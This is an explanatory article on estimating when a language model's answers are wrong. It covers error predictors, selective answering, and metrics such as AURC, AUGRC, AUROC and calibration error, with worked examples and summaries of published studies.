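# Predicting when a language model is wrong: error predictors and selective answering

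## What it means to predict a language model's errors

A language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Error prediction means estimating how likely each answer is to be wrong. An *error predictor* is a separate model trained to make this estimate, and the *base model* is the language model that produces the answers. Some researchers call the error predictor a calibrator, a selector or a correctness model. The main use of the estimates is *selective answering*, in which a system shows the answers that look most trustworthy and withholds the rest. Researchers also use selective answering to test the estimates, because better estimates leave fewer errors among the answers shown.

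### One question in four steps

Suppose a base model is asked who received a US presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. The correct answer is Richard Nixon. Gerald Ford granted the pardon, so most text about the event mentions both names, and a model could easily pick the wrong one. In the first step, the base model answers the question, in this example with "Gerald Ford".

In the second step, a *grader* compares the answer with a reference and gives it a *correctness label* of right or wrong. The simplest grader is a string-matching program, which standardizes capitalization and punctuation and checks whether the result is on a list of accepted answers. Other graders include people, exact checkers such as a program that runs generated code, and other language models. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a grading prompt that contains the question, the true answer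 and the predicted answer, and asks for only "YES" or "NO". All of these graders would mark "Gerald Ford" wrong.

Third, the error predictor receives the question and the answer, perhaps with some information about how the base model arrived at it, and returns a *confidence score*, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Fourth, the system compares the score with a threshold. If the score is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.85, the user sees "I don't know" instead of the answer.

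The grader needs a reference answer, and nobody has one for the questions that real users ask. Grading therefore happens beforehand, when developers train the error predictor on questions with known answers and then test it on different ones. In daily use, only the other three steps run.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, carried out all four with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. They had it write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and labelled the 8,000 answers by string matching. They then kept the base model fixed and trained a small set of added weights to predict the label from the question and answer alone. For comparison, they asked the base model whether each of its answers was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as the confidence score. They tested both scores on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions,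 at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

Such a test measures *coverage*, the share of questions that the system answers, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. Both are needed because a system can avoid all errors by answering nothing. Averaged over the two thresholds, the base model's own score gave a coverage of 20.2% and a risk of 23.0%, while the trained error predictor gave 30.9% and 14.5%. On 2,000 questions, that is roughly 400 answers with 93 wrong for the base model's score, and roughly 620 answers with 90 wrong for the error predictor.

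On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the error predictor still beat the base model's own score. But Terven and colleagues' scoring rule subtracts more for a wrong answer than it adds for a right one, and under that rule a system that always said "I don't know" would have done better than either. The change of question set is an example of *domain shift*, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Under domain shift, the base model makes more mistakes, and the error predictor has to judge answers unlike those it learned from. The drop in the base model's accuracy can be large. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small language model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. It got 81% of new SQuAD questions right, but only 18% of the questions in another collection,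 SearchQA.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It can *rank* well, so that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It can also be well *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right.

Suppose a system gives four answers. The two right ones score 0.99 and 0.98, and the two wrong ones score 0.97 and 0.96. The ranking is perfect, so a threshold between 0.97 and 0.98 would release both right answers and neither wrong one. But the scores are poorly calibrated, because they average 0.975 and only half the answers are right. Someone who set the threshold at 0.9, expecting at most one error in ten, would release all four answers.

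If half the answers are right and every answer gets the same score, 0.5, the calibration is perfect but the score is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. More generally, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy brings the usual measure of calibration error to zero. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a similar pair of examples to argue that researchers should report both calibration and ranking, and notes that earlier work on semantic uncertainty had mostly reported ranking alone.

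*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), which describes the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, illustrates the value of ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. It compares two imaginary systems that each know the answer to 40% of the questions. One ranks its answers perfectly, so if it answers only the half of the questions it ranks highest, it gets 80% of those right. The other has no useful ranking and gets 40% right no matter how few questions it answers.

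Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Terven and colleagues fitted two numbers on 500 labelled answers, one to stretch the raw score and one to shift it, before converting the result to a probability. As long as the stretch is positive, this kind of adjustment changes what the scores mean but keeps their order, so it cannot fix a score that ranks badly. Fixing the ranking requires new information about the answers. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, contains examples of both problems. The raw probabilities from models acting as verifiers were overconfident, but a combination of two such verifiers became well calibrated after a simple adjustment. No threshold on self-consistency, which measures how often a model's repeated attempts agree, gave a low-risk set of answers, because even the answers with the most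 agreement contained too many errors.

Under domain shift, a calibration error that differs between groups of questions becomes a ranking error when one threshold is applied to all of them. Kamath and colleagues studied *MaxProb*, the baseline that uses the probability of the model's top answer as the confidence score. An answer with a MaxProb of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time if the question came from SQuAD, and about 45% of the time if it came from elsewhere. MaxProb might still rank the answers well within each group, but when the groups are mixed, doubtful answers to unfamiliar questions get the same score as fairly safe answers to familiar ones.

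Current scores are useful but far from perfect at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published values for realistic factual questions and finds them clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. It estimates that AUROC must reach about 0.95 before withholding answers can remove errors without much loss of usefulness. A later study, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), reports 0.88 for a trained confidence component and 0.80 for a model built from decision trees. With a threshold of 0.5, the better of the two raised the share of given answers that were right from 81% to 95%, but it also withheld about a quarter of the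 right answers.

### Why use a separate model

The base model already computes probabilities, but the way it is trained gives a reason to train a second model to predict its errors. In *maximum likelihood* training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the reference texts in the training data as probable as possible, usually with one reference per input. This produces a single setting of the parameters, and the model's probabilities describe which text is likely given that setting. They don't represent the possibility that the setting itself is poor, for instance because the training data hardly covered the subject. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that most language systems have no mechanism or incentive to represent uncertainty about their own correctness.

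A principled alternative is a Bayesian method, which keeps a whole distribution over parameter settings, so that disagreement among the plausible settings shows up as doubt about the answer. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach and its main drawback, which is that exact computation is infeasible and has to be approximated. Some approximations are slow. Kamath and colleagues tried one that takes 30 times as long because it runs the model 30 times per question, with different random parts switched off each time.

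The argument from maximum likelihood shows that nothing guarantees a link between a model's probabilities and its errors, but a link may still exist. Baan, Fernández and their co-authors concede that a quantity can be useful for a purpose that nobody designed it for, and MaxProb is a good example. When Kamath and colleagues tested on questions from a single source, MaxProb did about as well as their trained error predictor. The benefit of a second model depends on the setting, though, and the error predictor did better when familiar and unfamiliar questions were mixed, which is more likely in a deployed product.

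Asking the base model to judge its own answer has a different weakness, which is that its confidence can depend on who gave the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated answers to multiple-choice questions. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model. A separately trained error predictor can at least learn from labels how much to discount this overconfidence.

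Errors also follow patterns that a second model can learn. *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction* (Gandrabur and Foster, 2003) gives three practical reasons for using a second model, and they still hold. First, it can use information that helps in judging an answer but not in choosing one. For example, the length of a passage doesn't help identify the right phrase within it, but a longer passage contains more wrong phrases to pick. Second, it is much smaller than the base model, so developers can retrain it quickly for a new domain. Third, its task is easier because it assesses only the few best outputs, while the base model must spread probability over every possible text.

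### Earlier systems and the 2024 proposal

Gandrabur and Foster took the idea from speech recognition, where it was already common. Question answering had a similar method called *answer validation*. In *Is It the Right Answer?* (2002), Magnini, Negri and colleagues judged a proposed answer by counting the web pages where it appeared with the question's keywords. If "Washington" often occurs near "capital" and "USA", it is probably the capital of the USA. Their best variant agreed with human judges on 81% of 2,726 question-answer pairs.

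Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* system, had something very close to a modern error predictor. Murdock and Tesauro explain in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that hundreds of algorithms scored the evidence for each candidate answer, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) combined those scores into one confidence value. IBM's researchers learned the weights from 25,000 old clues with known right and wrong answers. They also tried decision trees, neural networks and other methods, but logistic regression consistently worked best. Watson pressed the buzzer when its confidence passed a threshold set by a separate game-strategy component.

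In machine translation this line of work became *quality estimation*, and *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) was an early landmark. Gandrabur and Foster tested error predictors on a tool that suggested the next few words to a human translator. They set each threshold so that the tool kept 80% of its right suggestions, then measured the share of wrong ones it caught. A small neural network raised that share from 66% to 77% for a base model with poor probabilities, but by only about one percentage point for two base models with better probabilities. For those two, a simpler network did worse than the base models' own probabilities. An error predictor has to improve on the probabilities the base model already provides, and it may add little when those are good.

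Drawing on this translation work, Baan and colleagues suggested in 2024 training a separate module to predict errors from three kinds of input. The first is the base model's probabilities, or a summary of them such as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The second is explanation features, which describe how the model reached its output, such as which words in the question influenced it most. The third is properties of the input. Ideally, they added, the module would also indicate how uncertain its own estimates are and identify particular kinds of error. One advantage of using a separate module is that the base model's probabilities can then be used to represent the range of answers that different people would give.

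The proposal is one paragraph in a position paper and comes with no experiment. Parts of it had already worked separately. Kamath and colleagues' error predictor used the base model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. It was not yet known whether adding explanations, or anything else, would improve on probabilities and simple input features.

Graders can mark an answer right or wrong, but nobody can observe the true probability that it is wrong, so error predictors cannot be tested against that probability directly. Baan and colleagues therefore pointed to selective answering as a proxy test. It needs only a score and a label for each answer, so researchers can use it to compare error predictors that work in quite different ways, and they can replace accuracy with another measure of quality. Baan and colleagues called such proxy tasks useful but also asked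 for more principled evaluation methods.

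## How selective answering scores an uncertainty estimate

Researchers cannot observe the true chance of error because they see only one outcome for each answer. If an error predictor gives a 30% chance of error and the answer is wrong, the true chance could still have been 5%, 30% or 95%.

Researchers can't find the true probability that a particular answer is right by asking the model the same question many times or by grouping answers with the same score. Repeating the question shows how much the model's answers vary, but the model can give the same wrong answer every time. If 30% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are wrong, the score is right on average for the group, but the group may contain some answers that are almost certainly right and others that are almost certainly wrong. A 2023 survey by Baan and colleagues describes several proxy tasks that researchers use instead.

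Selective answering is one of these proxies, and researchers can score it by counting errors. They still need a correctness label for every answer, including those the system would withhold, because the calculation covers every possible threshold. If the labels are wrong, the results are wrong too, as a later section discusses.

Other proxies are less direct. One checks whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data, which mostly tests the response to domain shift. Another uses the uncertainty estimate to choose new training examples, a method called active learning, and checks how much the model improves. Baan and colleagues report the objection that active learning results don't separate problems with the model from problems with the inference method.

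Selective answering uses only the order of the scores, so a score can be any real number. A calibration test needs values between 0 and 1, as Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) note in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. The definition of a good output can also vary. For example, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models that answer from retrieved documents, counts declining to answer as correct when the documents don't support an answer.

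### Ten answers and their risk-coverage curve

The table uses an example of ten answers, ranked from the highest confidence score to the lowest. The answers at ranks 3, 7, 9 and 10 are wrong, so the base model's accuracy is 60%. Each row shows what happens if the system gives every answer down to that rank and withholds the others.

| Lowest rank answered | Label at that rank | Coverage | Risk: wrong share of the answers given | Wrong answers given, as a share of all ten questions |
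|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The *risk-coverage curve* plots the fourth column against the third. It rises at each error and falls with each correct answer that follows, so giving fewer answers doesn't always lower the risk. In this example, the risk is lower at 60% coverage than at 30%.

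The simplest way to use the curve is to read off one point. *Risk at fixed coverage* is the height of the curve at a chosen coverage, for example 25% at 80% coverage. *Coverage at fixed accuracy* is the largest coverage at which the answers given meet an accuracy target. For a target of 80%, that coverage is 60%, because five of the first six answers are right but only five of the first seven are. These are the most useful measures for a developer who already knows what the product requires. But each depends on a single point on a jagged curve, and researchers comparing methods often have no particular product in mind, so they usually want one number that summarizes the whole curve.

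### The area under the curve

The most common such number is *AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve. With n answers, researchers usually compute it as the average of the n risks:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Rₖ is the risk when the system gives only its k most trusted answers, and lower values are better. The ten risks in the table average 0.222.

Some papers compute AURC slightly differently. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, which would give about 0.202 for the same ten answers. Tied scores are common when a model states its confidence in round numbers, and the arbitrary order of tied answers affects AURC. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, therefore averages over all possible orders within each tied group.

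An AURC of 0.222 means little without knowing the best possible value. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, worked it out by imagining a score that places every right answer above every wrong one. Risk then stays at zero until the right answers run out. In the example, the errors would move to ranks 7 to 10 and AURC would be 0.113. For a large test in which a share r of the answers is wrong, the best value is approximately

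r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

The *excess AURC*, or E-AURC, is the actual value minus the best possible one, here 0.109. Real scores are unlikely to reach zero excess, because the perfect ranking uses the labels themselves. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) divides the distance from the perfect curve into five sources of error, of which poor ranking is only one.

### Why a more accurate model can win with a worse score

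AURC depends heavily on how often the base model is right. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that an AURC of 0.05 can come from an ideal confidence score or a completely random one. By the formula above, a base model that is wrong 30% of the time gets about 0.05 if its answers are perfectly ranked. A base model that is wrong 5% of the time gets 0.05 with a random score, because its risk is about 5% at every coverage. If the second model's error rate fell to 4%, its AURC would be better (lower) than the first model's, even with a random score.

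Galil and colleagues give an example with two models that predict stock prices. One is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 for everything. The other is right only 40% of the time, but it always reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who ignores every prediction scored 0.4 would never lose money with the 40% model, while each prediction from the 95% model carries a 5% risk. Yet AURC favors the 95% model, at 0.05 against about 0.23. (Their paper prints 0.12 for the 40% model, which doesn't fit the formula, but the order is the same.)

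This also happens with real models. In a comparison of 523 image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet-V2-XL could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded it at every coverage below 50%. A hospital that needed more than 95% accuracy and chose between the two by AURC would pick EfficientNet-V2-XL, which can't reach it.

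E-AURC reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Galil and colleagues compared two models that give every answer the same confidence, so neither ranks its answers. The model with 80% accuracy gets an E-AURC of 0.178, and the one with 20% accuracy gets 0.318. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide E-AURC by the value that a random score would get for the same base model. On their *normalized AURC*, a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1, whatever the model's accuracy. The ten answers have a normalized AURC of 0.38.

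### Measures of ranking alone

*AUROC* is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. It does not take the base model's accuracy into account. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The error at rank 3 has two right answers above it, the error at rank 7 has five, and the errors at ranks 9 and 10 have six each. That makes 19 correctly ordered pairs, so AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Galil and colleagues cite studies in which people's confidence in their own answers typically has an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.75.

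In the stock example, the 40% model has a perfect AUROC of 1 and the 95% model has an AUROC of 0.5. These values correctly reflect the quality of the models' confidence scores, but they aren't enough to choose a model, because someone who needs a prediction for every stock would want the 95% model.

Some researchers also worry that AUROC favors less accurate models. Ding and colleagues built a semi-artificial case in which AUROC rose as a model made more mistakes. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) replies that real models don't follow this pattern. Across 484 image classifiers, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate.

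AUROC has another limitation that matters more for text. It requires every output to be either right or wrong, but translations and summaries are better or worse by degrees. To use AUROC on them, researchers must pick a quality level above which an output counts as right. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) observe in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that this choice has been quite arbitrary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

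Their benchmark instead uses the *prediction rejection ratio*, or PRR. It starts with all the outputs, withholds the least trusted ones step by step, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. It then compares the area under that curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect order:

PRR = (area for the score − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order)

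A perfect order scores 1, a random order scores about 0, and an order worse than random scores below 0. When outputs are either right or wrong, quality is accuracy, and this PRR equals 1 minus the normalized AURC. The ten answers have a PRR of 0.62.

Papers use the name PRR for several different calculations, however:

- Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, replace each rejected output with a correct one and keep it in the average. With right and wrong labels, this version equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.58 for the ten answers.
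- *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops after rejecting half of the outputs, on the grounds that rejecting more is rarely practical. The ten answers then get about 0.60.
- *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops after 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to match how common hallucinations are in each.

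The stopping point can change the score a great deal. If the calculation stopped after rejecting 20% of the answers, the ten answers would get a perfect score of 1, because the two least trusted answers are both wrong. Papers that use the full range still have to make small choices. For example, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) assigns a quality of 1 to the point where no outputs remain.

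The choice of quality measure can change which confidence score performs best. Vashurin and colleagues tested confidence scores on translations from two base models. When they graded the translations with COMET, a learned measure of quality, no method clearly won. When they used AlignScore, in which another language model compares the output with the reference, methods based on agreement between repeated outputs were clearly best. In summarization, one probability-based score did far better than its rivals under ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words, but not under AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that the problem is with ROUGE-L.

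### The case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC has a deeper problem than its dependence on accuracy. In their view, a measure should reflect accuracy as well, because a system can avoid showing errors either by making fewer of them or by withholding them. They set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

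1. It responds to both the base model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. Its assessment of the ranking is easy to interpret, as with AUROC, where each wrongly ordered pair counts equally.
4. It works with any confidence score.
5. It works with any definition of error.

They find that AURC fails the second and third because risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. One wrong answer makes the risk 100% if it is the only answer given, but 10% if the system gives nine correct answers as well. Averaging these risks therefore gives an error near the top of the ranking much more weight than one near the bottom. With ten answers, moving an error from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the AURC by 0.1, while moving one from rank 9 to rank 10 lowers it by only 0.011.

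As a result, a system can have lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than another and still get a better AURC. For example, suppose two systems each rank ten answers from most to least trusted. The first has errors at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10, so its accuracy is 60% and its AUROC is 0.75. The second has errors at ranks 4 to 8, so its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 0.60. The second system has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.340 against 0.358, because the first system's most trusted answer is wrong.

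Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions, not just the answered ones. The result is the *generalized risk*, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, shown in the last column of the table above. The *AUGRC* is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. For the ten answers it is 0.13, if the curve starts from zero errors at zero coverage and straight lines join the points. This means that, averaged over all coverages, the system answers 13% of the questions wrongly.

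When every answer is simply right or wrong, AUGRC also follows directly from accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

For the example, this is (5/24 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4² / 2) = 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. The 0.05 comes from wrongly ordered pairs, and the 0.08 would remain even with a perfect ranking because the base model is wrong on four questions. Moving an error down one rank always lowers AUGRC by the same amount, 0.01 for ten answers. In the comparison above, the 60% system gets 0.14 and the 50% system gets 0.225, so the system that is better in both respects gets the lower, better score.

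Here are the measures for the original ten answers, along with the values they would have with a perfect ranking and with a score that is identical for every answer.

| Measure | Ten-answer example | Perfect ranking | Same score for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 80% accuracy | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.222 | 0.113 | 0.400 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.109 | 0 | 0.287 |
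| Normalized AURC (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 1 | 0.5 |
| PRR, full range (higher is better) | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

To find out whether the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by each metric on six image datasets. They repeated the rankings on 500 random resamples of each test set to check that the differences were not due to chance. The top three changed with the metric on five of the six datasets.

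Some of the changes were large. In the results for the original test sets, one score rose from seventh to second on the BREEDS dataset. But when the researchers tuned each method separately for each measure, first place, sometimes shared, stayed the same on all six datasets, so someone who only wanted the best score would have made the same choice with AURC.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, DeepGamblers had better accuracy and a better ranking than a rival method but a worse AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446, caused the difference. Many of the most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the method's AURC was worse partly because of labeling mistakes.

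### How much of this applies to text

The arithmetic applies to any list of answers with scores and labels, so AURC weights confident errors just as heavily for a language model. The finding about five of the six datasets doesn't necessarily carry over, because it depends on how often confident errors occur, and Traub and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

The problem may be worse for text, because string matching can mark a right answer wrong for its phrasing, and some of those answers will have high scores. On a test of 500 questions where the base model is wrong 20% of the time, a perfect ranking gives an AURC of about 0.022 and an AUGRC of 0.020. If the grader wrongly marks the top-ranked answer as an error, AURC rises by about 0.014, more than half of its original value, while AUGRC rises by about 0.002.

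Researchers who study language models still use AURC, including in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, and it has its defenders. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, asked what AURC measures when the supply of test questions is unlimited. They showed that it is an ordinary average of the errors in which each error has a weight of

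−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of answers with an equal or lower score. The weights average 1 over all the answers, so AURC redistributes the base model's overall risk without adding to it. Zhou and colleagues also proved that the usual ways of estimating AURC from a finite test are biased in general but approach the true value as the test grows.

This gives AURC a firm statistical basis but doesn't resolve the objection. Zhou and colleagues describe the criticism without disputing it, and their formula confirms that the weights rise steeply toward the top of the ranking. An error in the middle has a weight of 0.69, one at the boundary of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6, and there is no upper limit. Under AUGRC, an error at the very top counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

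*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) argues more directly for AURC. It considered AUGRC but kept E-AURC as a main measure because AUGRC gives less weight to risk at low coverage, the region of interest. The heavier weight makes sense if a system will act only on its few most trusted outputs, because a mistake among them is then worse than one among lower-ranked outputs. The two measures mostly agreed on which methods were better, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

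For most question answering, this defense is weaker. A system that answers only a tenth of its questions is rarely worth deploying, and at least one group of hallucination researchers ignores everything below 50% coverage for that reason. When the useful range of coverage is known, it is better to report risk at a few points in that range or to average risk over it, as Galil and colleagues suggest. When the range is unknown, AUGRC is the safer summary. Reporting accuracy and AUROC as well shows whether a system does well because it answers more questions correctly or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold. This distinction also matters when developers choose a threshold.

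### Whether the number itself can be trusted

None of the measures so far reflects calibration. Suppose the ten answers have scores from 0.98 down to 0.62, in steps of 0.04. If a developer divided every score by ten, none of those measures would change, but the most trusted answer's score would fall from 0.98 to 0.098.

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups, called bins, according to their scores. In each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average score and the share of answers that are right, then average these differences with larger bins counting for more:

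ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

With five equally wide bins between 0 and 1, the original ten scores fall into two bins. The upper five scores average 0.90, and 80% of their answers are right. The lower five average 0.70, and 40% of their answers are right. The differences between average score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.3, so ECE is 0.20. Dividing the scores by ten puts all the answers in the lowest bin, with an average score of 0.08 and an accuracy of 60%, and ECE rises to 0.52.

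ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins instead of five, the original scores have an ECE of 0.22. Some papers, including *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, use the midpoint of each bin instead of its average score, which gives 0.21. Ten answers are far too few for a real calibration test, but this dependence on bins is a recognized weakness of ECE on large datasets too.

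Among Galil and colleagues' 523 classifiers, the best model by AUROC was not always the best calibrated, but *temperature scaling* improved both AUROC and ECE for most of them. This method divides a model's raw scores for all the possible answers by the same number before converting them to probabilities. The top answer to each question stays the same, but its probability also depends on how close the other answers' scores are, so scaling can change the order in which questions rank by confidence.

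A low ECE describes a set of answers, not any particular one. Baan and colleagues (2024) warn that the trust a developer gains from a good calibration result might not carry over to a single future prediction. They also knew of no study testing whether people find systems with a lower ECE more trustworthy.

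## Predicting errors from output probabilities and input features

The confidence scores that require the least computation use probabilities the base model already computes when it answers. An error predictor can learn from labelled answers how to combine several of these scores with simple facts about the question. The main question is how much better this combination predicts errors than the scores alone.

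### Scores from the base model's output

MaxProb is easiest to define when the base model chooses from a fixed list of answers. In *extractive* question answering, each question comes with a passage, and the model must pick a stretch of text from it. The model gives every possible stretch a probability and answers with the most probable one. MaxProb is that highest probability:

MaxProb = max p(y | x)

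Here x is the question with its passage, and y runs over all the candidate answers.

A model that writes freely has no such list. It produces one *token* at a time, a word or a piece of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers usually add logarithms instead:

log p(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L

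Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, even when every token has a fairly high probability. The *length-normalized log-probability* corrects for this by dividing the sum of the token log-probabilities by the number of tokens, L. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72, while a ten-token answer with 0.9 at every step has a probability of only 0.35. Their average log-probabilities are −0.16 and −0.11, so the longer answer scores better after normalization. *Perplexity*, another common score, is computed from the same average and ranks answers identically, except that lower values are better.

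Averaging uncertainty over all the tokens in an answer can hide high uncertainty at the one token that is wrong. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the example of a question whose answer was December 15, 2022. The model gave the right day and month but the wrong year, 2021. If the model was uncertain only at the year, the confident tokens around it would lower the average uncertainty. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) therefore combines the average uncertainty of the tokens with the highest uncertainty at any token. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score needed only one answer per question and did about as well as methods that sample several.

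Wording causes a different problem. "Nixon", "Richard Nixon" and "President Nixon" are the same answer, but the model has to divide its probability among them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to deal with this. The system samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. In the version described in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, two answers belong together if a second model judges that each implies the other. If the M groups contain shares p₁ to p_M of the answers, then

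semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M)

Suppose seven of ten sampled answers mean Nixon and three mean Ford. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. High entropy indicates doubt, so the confidence score is the negative of the entropy. The score applies to the question as a whole, so "Nixon" and "Ford" would get the same score.

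Semantic entropy usually separates correct answers from wrong ones better than a single answer's token probabilities do. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with six open models. Perplexity, which is computed from the token probabilities, had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.76, and semantic entropy's was 0.04 to 0.07 higher for every model. Semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers per question.

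Semantic entropy fails when the base model keeps making the same mistake. Pawar and colleagues looked at the questions that models got wrong in seven datasets. For 39% to 99% of those questions, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning, so the semantic entropy was zero. Token probabilities can still show uncertainty in such cases. In six of the seven datasets, the typical wrong answer had less certain tokens than the typical right one. But 21% to 56% of these repeated mistakes had more certain tokens than the typical right answer, so neither score would have caught them.

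### A seven-feature error predictor

Kamath and colleagues built their error predictor for a product whose users ask a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They assumed that the developers have examples of one unfamiliar kind, but not of the kind that users will ask. Their base model was BERT, an early language model, trained on SQuAD. They drew the unfamiliar questions from five other datasets, using one dataset for the *known* unfamiliar questions, which helped train the error predictor, and another for the *unknown* ones in the test. The results below are averages over all 20 pairings.

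The procedure had five steps:

1. Kamath and colleagues set aside 1,600 SQuAD questions that the base model had not trained on and added 1,600 from the known domain. Held-out questions are necessary because a model is unusually accurate on its own training data, so its behavior there is a poor guide to its errors on new questions.
2. The base model answered them, and a program marked each answer right if it exactly matched an accepted one.
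3. For each answer, they recorded seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the base model's five highest probabilities.
4. They trained a *random forest* to predict the correctness label from the features. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each learned from a random sample of the data, and the confidence score is their combined estimate that the answer is right. Another 800 questions served to choose its settings.
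5. They scored the answers to 8,000 new questions, half from SQuAD and half from the unknown domain, and found the threshold that answered the most questions at 80% accuracy.

The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, as in their paper.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AURC × 100 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.54 |
| MaxProb, with the base model also trained on the known domain | 51.8% | 22.8% | 19.61 |
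| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.27 |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.47 |
| Perfect ranking of the original base model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.64 |

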